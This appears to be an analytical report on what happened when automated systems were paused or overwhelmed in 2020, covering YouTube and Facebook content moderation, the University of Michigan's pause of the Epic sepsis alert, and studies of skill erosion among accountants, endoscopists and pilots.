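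On a press call on March 18, 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why it was difficult to have moderators work from home (Facebook, 2020). In the office, moderators who spend hours looking at posts about suicide get counseling and compulsory breaks, and he doubted that Facebook could ensure either at home. Most moderators worked for contractors, so Facebook also had to negotiate new arrangements with those companies, and some of the material contained users' private data. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, later said that it is very hard for moderators to review graphic content at home "with people around them" (The Jakarta Post, 2020).

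Facebook sent home at least 15,000 reviewers, according to IPS News' *Facebook wants content reviewers back ASAP, slows return plan for most employees*. It kept them on full pay even if they couldn't do their normal work. Less experienced full-time employees took over the hardest part of the job, which was reviewing the most sensitive material, such as posts about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism. Skill mattered to some extent, because the company had to train those employees first, as the NZ Herald reported.

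Zuckerberg expected the effect to vary by type of content. Facebook's software already found 98% or 99% of the terrorist content that the company removed, so he didn't expect it to miss much more in the short term. In less urgent categories, he said, Facebook might be "a little less effective in the near term". He also warned that the models would get worse over time without people to train them.

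### YouTube removes videos without review

YouTube had to decide what to do with flagged videos that reviewers had no time to check. Suppose software flags 100 videos, 70 of them break the rules, and reviewers have time for only 50. If YouTube removes only the videos that reviewers confirm, it takes down about 35 bad ones and leaves about 35 online. If it also removes the 50 that nobody checked, it takes down all 70 bad videos and about 15 good ones.

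YouTube chose to remove too many videos rather than too few. In March, it warned creators that software would start taking down some videos without human review and that appeals would take longer. It promised not to issue strikes, which can cost creators their channels, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and the number of videos removed on suspicion of either more than tripled.

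| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter, published by March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% |

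The 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Google later corrected its appeals data for that period, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. For early 2020, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million removals, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The exact numbers of appeals in 2020 come from MyJoyOnline, and the last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

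YouTube's video removals roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, but the increase over the year was closer to 25%. YouTube had removed just under 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to The Verge (2020). Removals were higher still in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no lockdown, at about 12.1 million, according to the Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*.

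The share of appeals that succeeded is better evidence that the decisions had got worse. It doubled while creators were also appealing twice as often. Software's role in finding videos had probably changed much less. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the videos removed that spring. Two years later the figure was 93%, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. But in 2020 the software was also making many of the final decisions.

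The number of videos YouTube removed by mistake is unknown, because creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. The promise not to issue strikes was fair to creators, but it gave them less reason to appeal. If only one in ten of the other 11 million removals was a mistake, YouTube wrongly removed about 1.1 million videos that it never restored, compared with the 161,000 it did restore. The real number could well be higher, because reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, and they would presumably have cleared some of the five million or so extra videos removed that spring.

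By September YouTube was using more human moderators again. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, explained why in a Financial Times article by Barker and Murphy, which appears in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020). He said the software was good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not so good at deciding which ones to remove. People made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Mohan still valued the software's speed, since more than half of the removed videos had come down before anyone watched them. He did not say how many of YouTube's roughly 10,000 reviewers had returned.

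YouTube also put extra staff on appeals in the spring, when it expected the software to make more errors. This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because half of the appeals turned out to be justified, and a reviewer checking removals at random would probably have found fewer mistakes per hour. However, it only helped creators who knew they could appeal and did so.

### Facebook removes more hate speech and less self-harm

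Facebook's removals rose in some categories and fell in others. The figures here count posts that the company "took action on", which usually means removing them or covering them with a warning. They come from its quarterly reports and the data tables in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Posts acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
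| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better detection software in English, Spanish, Arabic and other languages. He said Facebook relies heavily on people to moderate content involving suicide and child exploitation. When a reviewer confirms that an image breaks the rules, software can find and remove identical or nearly identical copies. If each confirmed image has twenty copies in circulation, losing a reviewer who would have confirmed 50 images in a day means about 1,000 fewer removals.

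On Facebook itself, the company acted on 1.7 million suicide and self-injury posts in the first quarter of 2020 and only 911,000 in the second, even though Zuckerberg had promised to put more people on this work. But Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports 5 million for the last quarter of 2019. Since most of the decline came before April, and moderators were at home for only about the last two weeks of the first quarter, something other than the lockdown must explain much of it.

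The counts also don't measure how much harmful material people saw. Rosen said that reviewers concentrated on the worst posts within each category, so the ones they missed may have been milder. A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking posts. Facebook did not calculate it that quarter for nudity or graphic violence because it prioritized removing content. For suicide and self-injury, it said only that prevalence was below 0.05%, so a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04% would not have been visible.

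Facebook also lost much of its record of mistakes, because it couldn't always offer appeals. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Instagram had no appeals at all in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram had removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content and later restored 690 of them, 500 after an appeal. In the second quarter, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. This roughly tenfold drop in restored posts isn't evidence that the software had become more accurate, because users couldn't appeal.

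On Facebook, by contrast, the company restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed as terrorist content that quarter, all without an appeal. That is about 6%, up from 3% the quarter before. Facebook could evidently find mistakes on its own when it looked for them, and its software seems to have been making more.

By the autumn, enforcement on Instagram was back to its old levels in the categories where it had collapsed. Rosen (2020) said in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that reviewers were still short-handed but were giving priority to suicide and child nudity. He credited better software for a general rise in the share of bad posts that Facebook found before users reported them. The report doesn't separate the effect of better software from that of returning reviewers, but the number of suicide posts Instagram acted on fell from 1.3 million to 0.3 million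 and recovered within six months, which looks more like reviewers leaving and returning than like a steady improvement in software.

### Getting more out of the reviewers who were left

Gram Vaani runs telephone forums in India where callers record and listen to voice messages. Its moderators were still working, but they suddenly had far too many messages to handle. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) reports that more than a million people used the forums in the first months of India's lockdown and left over 20,000 recordings, many of them about food shortages or being stranded far from home.

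Gram Vaani rushed out an early version of automated moderation tools it was developing. It also added a simple menu option that asked callers whether they needed emergency help or wanted to leave a report, so that staff could pass on urgent calls without listening to everything else first. One moderator said that machine learning had helped "a lot" and that the four people on the team could each get through 400 items a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is 72 seconds per item. The moderator gave no figure from before the tools were introduced, and nobody seems to have checked the quality of these quick decisions.

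Facebook mostly needed its moderators back. By August many were reviewing from home and a smaller number in offices, so some of the work that had seemed impossible to do at home in March could be done there. Zuckerberg had named reviewers of terrorism and self-harm posts among the first employees he wanted to return. The most sensitive material still had to be reviewed in an office during the pandemic. In November, Michigan Public (2020) reported on an open letter from moderators protesting about their working conditions. Their employer replied that the work was essential and that "it cannot be carried out from home".

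## A hospital that paused its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model's sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many of them. Hospitals differ from most firms because doctors and nurses watch the same patients as the software, day and night. But few organizations left such a clear record of switching off a model that spring. The date of the pause is known to within about a week, and researchers later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals.

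### How the alert worked

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Patients urgently need antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

The Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a hospital's electronic patient records to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it updates about every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells the records software, released the first version in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that many lenders use. Epic had fitted it to data on past patients at three health care organizations, which did not include Michigan.

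Staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said the score is a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Even if the scores were exactly right, about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so nurses were already getting many false alarms before the pandemic.

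### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the hospital paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 inpatient. To check whether the nurses' complaints matched a real rise in alerts, they took the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted how many patients reached a score of 6 each day. They counted each patient at most once a day, so staff may have received more alerts than the study shows.

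| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

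The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% in the week that began 21 days before the first case to 21% in the week that began 21 days after it. Total daily alerts rose by 43% over the same period, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

Some of the increase in the share came from the drop in the number of patients. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, and people who come in for a planned operation are usually less ill than other inpatients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14% with no extra alerts. But there were also 410 more alerts a day, which the drop in patients can't explain.

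Sicker patients could explain the extra alerts, even if the model was as accurate as before. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and the model flags 2% of those in for planned surgery and 14% of the rest on a given day. The hospital then cancels the surgery, some other patients stay away, and 200 people with COVID-19 arrive, of whom the model flags 34% a day.

| | Patients before | Alerts before | Patients after | Alerts after |
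|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery | 400 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Other patients | 600 | 84 | 450 | 63 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 68 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92 | 650 | 131 |

In this invented hospital, alerts rise by 42% and the share of patients with an alert goes from 9% to 20%, close to the real figures. The 34% is a guess, but COVID-19 inpatients were very ill. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of them died or had to move to intensive care in the first wave.

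### Whether the extra alerts were false

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their count whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Singh and their colleagues are more definite in their letter, where they attribute "spurious alerting" to dataset shift and argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In April 2020, a virus caused many of the fevers. Singh also co-wrote the later study of 24 hospitals, which gives dataset shift only as a possible cause of the increase.

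Some evidence suggests that the model did not become less accurate. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to Kamran and colleagues, the study found that the model distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

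These findings can both be right. If COVID-19 adds a few points to everyone's score, the sickest COVID-19 patients still score highest, but many more of the less sick patients reach the threshold of 6. A lender whose scores rose this way can raise its cut-off, and Michigan could have tried a threshold of 7 or 8, which is still within Epic's recommended range. The published accounts don't mention whether the hospital considered this. A higher threshold would also have missed more patients, and the model already missed most cases of sepsis at 6.

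Correct alerts could also have been a nuisance. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. A nurse who answered an accurate alert about a COVID-19 patient might have started a routine that didn't suit the patient's illness.

### Who noticed and who decided

Nurses noticed the problem first. Singh said they reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". They could take their complaints to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which had the authority to stop the alerts. At many of the firms that struggled in 2020, it is hard to tell who, if anyone, had the authority to stop a model.

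An automatic count of alerts might not have revealed the problem much sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily total was slightly below normal in the second week of the pandemic and only 9% above its earlier level in the third. It jumped in the fourth week, when Michigan paused the alerts. The share of patients with an alert would have been a better warning sign, since it had already reached 15% in the third week.

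Finlayson recommends using both kinds of warning. Clinicians should report when a model's predictions don't match their own judgment. The committee should make reporting easy, tell clinicians what it did about each report, and monitor the model. The letter's example of an earlier failure is Google Flu Trends, an online tool for tracking influenza that missed the swine flu epidemic.

No other automatic system seems to have replaced the alerts. Hospitals had older warning systems based on simple clinical rules, but no account describes Michigan bringing one back. Doctors and nurses had to recognize sepsis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and test results, as they had all along.

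The model apparently kept running. Kamran and colleagues had its scores for adult inpatients at Michigan up to December 2020, months after the alerts stopped. The hospital had therefore paused the model's use in care but still had a record of its predictions.

### Why the hospital could do without the alert

Falling back on clinicians' judgment was easy because the alert had only supplemented their ordinary work. Doctors could always order antibiotics without waiting for a score. Pausing the alert also reduced the work of Michigan's nurses when they had very little time to spare, whereas switching off a model in most of the business cases created work, since someone still had to set the order or judge the loan.

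Clinicians were also usually ahead of the model. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers measured the model's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted every score until patients met the criteria, but only 0.47 when they counted just the scores before the clinicians' first order.

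One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Prescribing antibiotics for suspected sepsis could therefore raise a patient's score and trigger an alert about a condition the doctor had already recognized.

The pause probably did little harm. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) allows a rough estimate, using 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model flagged 6,971 of them, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. In only 183 of those 843 cases, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. That is about four a week, or one in every 38 patients flagged. An alert might have helped these patients, and four a week is a serious number if it would have saved some of them. But nurses would have had to respond to about 150 flagged patients a week to find them, and in April 2020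 they would have had to find them among many more alerts.

A randomized trial gives more reason to worry about switching the alerts off. From August to December 2019, staff in one emergency department saw the model's alerts for 285 patients, while the researchers silenced them for another 313. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner and spent more of the next 28 days out of hospital, according to ContagionLive's *prospective real world study finds epic sepsis model speeds antibiotics*. But Kamran and colleagues cite another emergency department study in which patients did not get antibiotics sooner. The trial also took place before the pandemic, when staff had more time to respond to each alert.

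No one appears to have published outcomes for Michigan's patients during the pause. A simple comparison of deaths from sepsis before and after April 2020 would be almost useless, because the patients had changed so much. The hospital could instead use the scores it kept to find patients who would have triggered an alert, then check how long they waited for treatment. This still wouldn't measure how other patients benefited when nurses didn't have to answer false alarms.

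The date the alerts came back is also missing from the public record. Finlayson wrote in the July 2021 letter that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, which sounds permanent, while Wong and colleagues call it a pause. When their study came out in late 2021, Singh spoke of the threshold of 6 in the present tense, so the alerts had probably returned by then. They were certainly running again before November 2024, when the hospital began collecting data on a new version. The pause may have lasted a few weeks or more than a year.

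A long pause would be a harder test, and so would a pause at a hospital where staff had relied on alerts for many years and might have lost some of their own skill. Epic released the model only in 2018, so Michigan's clinicians had had it for at most two years.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a machine learning model built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Ninety-five health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, which came from Epic.

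The second version had an AUROC between 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland when tested on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The first version, scored silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan developed sepsis, and staff there would have to check about 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours.

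The larger change is that the new version seems to find patients before clinicians do. Its AUROC at Michigan was still 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinicians' first order. For the patients it flagged correctly, the warning came a median of 7.1 hours before that order. The study did not test whether the earlier warnings helped patients, but a hospital that paused this version would probably lose more than Michigan did in 2020.

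Two other studies ran the second version silently, so staff never saw the scores. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, using each patient's highest score, as most studies do. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients, and doing so would probably have helped.

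Hospitals can protect nurses from so many alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, as the four-system study recommends. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced the later, correct one.

None of these studies covers a sudden change in patients like the one in April 2020. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, so the training data can't include patients with a disease that emerges later.

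## Whether people lose the ability to work without a model

Clinicians at Michigan's hospital kept diagnosing sepsis themselves while the alerts ran, so they were still in practice when the hospital paused the alerts. When software does a whole task, people stop practicing it, and they may not find out how much they have forgotten until the software fails. Researchers studied this problem in factories and aircraft long before companies used machine learning to forecast sales.

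### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching the machine doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over.

Experienced operators who control a plant by hand make a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. After years of only watching, they may overcorrect and make the output swing above and below the target. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustments. They also have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job is hardest.

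Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people remember what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors have not, so the worst loss may come years after automation, when the last experienced operators retire.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel. This matters less to a planner, who can usually spend a morning looking at recent sales before changing a forecast. Lost knowledge is a more serious problem for planners, because someone who has approved a model's numbers for five years can still enter a forecast but may no longer know how far a product's sales usually fall after a promotion.

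Asking people to check the machine's work is weak protection. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or training them on a simulator. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper draws on other people's studies of operators and doesn't measure how fast any skill fades.

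### Four things an organization can lose

To work without a model, an organization needs skilled staff, the tools and data they used, and the authority to act, and it can lose any of these. Suppose a company has 20 planners who each work 40 hours a week and take four minutes to forecast a product by hand. It then introduces a model, and over the next few years it becomes less able to go back to forecasting by hand.

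| Change | Products the planners could forecast in a week |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| Six planners leave | 8,400 |
| The other 14 are out of practice and need six minutes | 5,600 |
| The old spreadsheets are gone, so each forecast takes 12 minutes | 2,800 |
| A manager has to approve every forecast and can handle 500 a week | 500 |

The first three losses compound one another, while the approval rule limits what planners can do, however skilled they are. The rule is also the easiest problem to fix, because an executive can drop it in an afternoon. Hiring and training planners takes months, and data that nobody saved may be impossible to recover.

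A lack of staff or authority can look like lost skill from outside. Before or during 2020, Amazon's vendor managers lost much of their authority to override the software and airlines lost staff, while many online lenders had never employed people to judge loans. Retraining would have done little for a vendor manager who wasn't allowed to place the order.

### Accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes office workers who had to go back to manual work after seven years. The study took place at an international accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which the paper calls AccComp. Some of its accountants handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars.

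A company spreads the cost of such an asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Its accounts and its tax return can follow different schedules, and somebody has to track the gap. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value, or €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the gap is €23,750. If nobody records it, the books and the tax forms stop matching, and the error gets harder to trace each year.

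From 2008, AccComp used a program that calculated all this and produced a finished tax report. The program seems to have applied tax rules that its maker kept up to date, so it probably wasn't machine learning, but it replaced the accountants' reasoning as well as their arithmetic. In 2015, managers simplified the firm's IT by moving everything to one new accounting system. It had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel.

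The researchers arrived in November 2016 to ask how automation affects accountants in general. Three experienced accountants surprised them by saying they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the old program, and the researchers then concentrated on this problem. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including AccComp's managers, the program's maker, and an expert from the national accounting association.

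Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two depreciation schedules. The old program had done so automatically, and one accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" about some of the things it did. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the missing amounts. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

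Lost skill was only part of the trouble at AccComp. Its main in-house expert on the program disliked the decision to drop it and left soon afterwards, and the remaining accountants no longer had their main tool. They still had full authority because they had always been legally responsible for the records.

Two of the accountants had joined AccComp at about the time it introduced the program. They knew the ordinary cases but had never learned the harder ones, so they had never had some of the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten. Bainbridge had expected this to happen with later generations of operators, but at AccComp it happened in only seven years.

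Nobody noticed earlier because the results were good. Questions from the tax agency, once a routine part of the job, almost stopped after AccComp adopted the program, because the reports contained fewer errors. Explanations of the program's calculations were available, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One said she had pasted the program's suggested answers into her replies to the agency. AccComp made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. It encouraged the others to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and it never tested what they knew.

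To recover their skills, the accountants studied old client files and worked backwards from the program's Excel forms to see how it had reached its numbers. They read its manual and the tax law and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, roughly two years after the decision to drop the program, whereas a clothing chain falling back on human judgment in March 2020 had a few days to adjust.

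The case depends on what people remembered, and nobody tested the accountants before or during the seven years. Some of their difficulty must have come from the extra work, since even an expert takes longer to produce the report in Excel than with a program that does it at the push of a button. But extra work doesn't explain why they missed a step they didn't know existed. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), and a press article, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* (Athow, 2025), cover the same firm, so they are not further cases.

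AccComp also had an easier time than a firm in a sudden crisis would. It chose when to switch, tax rules hadn't changed radically, and the consultants were available to help. If the same program had failed for all its customers in one week, the consultants could not have helped them all.

### Doctors working with the AI switched off

Medical researchers have measured whether doctors lose skill after using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers then used the system on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

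The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

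The main objection is that the doctors' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how tired or rushed the doctors were.

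The study's data give some support to the objection. In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the aided rate should have been at least as high as the old one. Something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered both the aided and unaided rates. The evidence for this is also weak, because the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

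A few doctors also accounted for much of the fall. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the two centers with the highest starting rates had unusually good results at first and then returned to more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

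A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, because such polyps can be recorded without waiting for a laboratory result, unlike adenomas.

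| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of a finding, which would lower the rate from 28.3% to about 23%. In the less experienced group, three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to show whether any of them had got worse. Ordinary learning over the intervening months could also have hidden some loss.

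The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors still used AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to spot an adenoma but could easily become less watchful. If so, an organization that switches off a model in a sudden shock should expect its staff to do worst at the start, when it most needs their judgment.

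The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with the AI than without it. Perhaps they mostly ignored it and so never came to depend on it. A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

### Pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off, yet most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well.

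The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handled. When they had to navigate without it, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. When an altimeter failed, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with it, but 12 followed it until they had strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. Pilots who had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

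Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying without automation, and they had not tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so automation may not have caused all of the errors. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does, but it could also mean that inattentive pilots make more mistakes with or without automation.

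Pilots' manual flying skill does suffer somewhat. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible with those of the smaller study, because a pilot can fly less precisely without making an error large enough to count in that study.

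A planner's work is more like navigating a plane than steering it. Most planners would remember how to enter a new forecast, which takes only a few keystrokes. It is harder to notice which forecasts no longer make sense, work out why, and decide what to check next. If planners are like the pilots, they would lose these abilities first, and long experience would not fully prevent the loss.

### Not finding a loss and not looking for one

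The Norwegian researchers looked for a loss of skill and found no significant one. Most accounts of 2020 can't support even that conclusion, because they didn't test skill. MIT Sloan Management Review asked data directors what their departments had done, and the conference reports on airlines only describe manual forecasting. Neither source mentions lost skill, but that isn't evidence that staff had kept it.

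The studies that measured people's decisions mostly involved people who made such decisions regularly. The car-loan analysts in Khoei's study judged applications every day, so their good results are weak evidence about lenders whose staff had stopped doing so. The online grocer's buyers regularly adjusted safety stock but did worse than a formula. Poor decisions in 2020 don't prove that skills had eroded, since people who had never stopped doing the work also made them.

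Medicine has a similar gap in evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. For most medical tasks, it is still unknown whether clinicians who use AI lose skill.

To show that automation eroded a skill, researchers would need results for the same people before and after automation, or a comparable group who kept working by hand. A company could collect similar data by having a planner forecast sales of 20 randomly chosen products each week before seeing the model's numbers. At two minutes per product, this would take 40 minutes a week and produce about 1,000 forecasts a year to compare with actual sales.

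The company should compare the planner with a fixed rule, such as a moving average, as well as with the model. A planner may fall further behind the model each year because the planner is getting worse or because the model is getting better. The rule doesn't change, so a planner who used to beat it and no longer does has probably lost some skill, unless demand has become easier or harder to predict. The exercise would also give the planner some of the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

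### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

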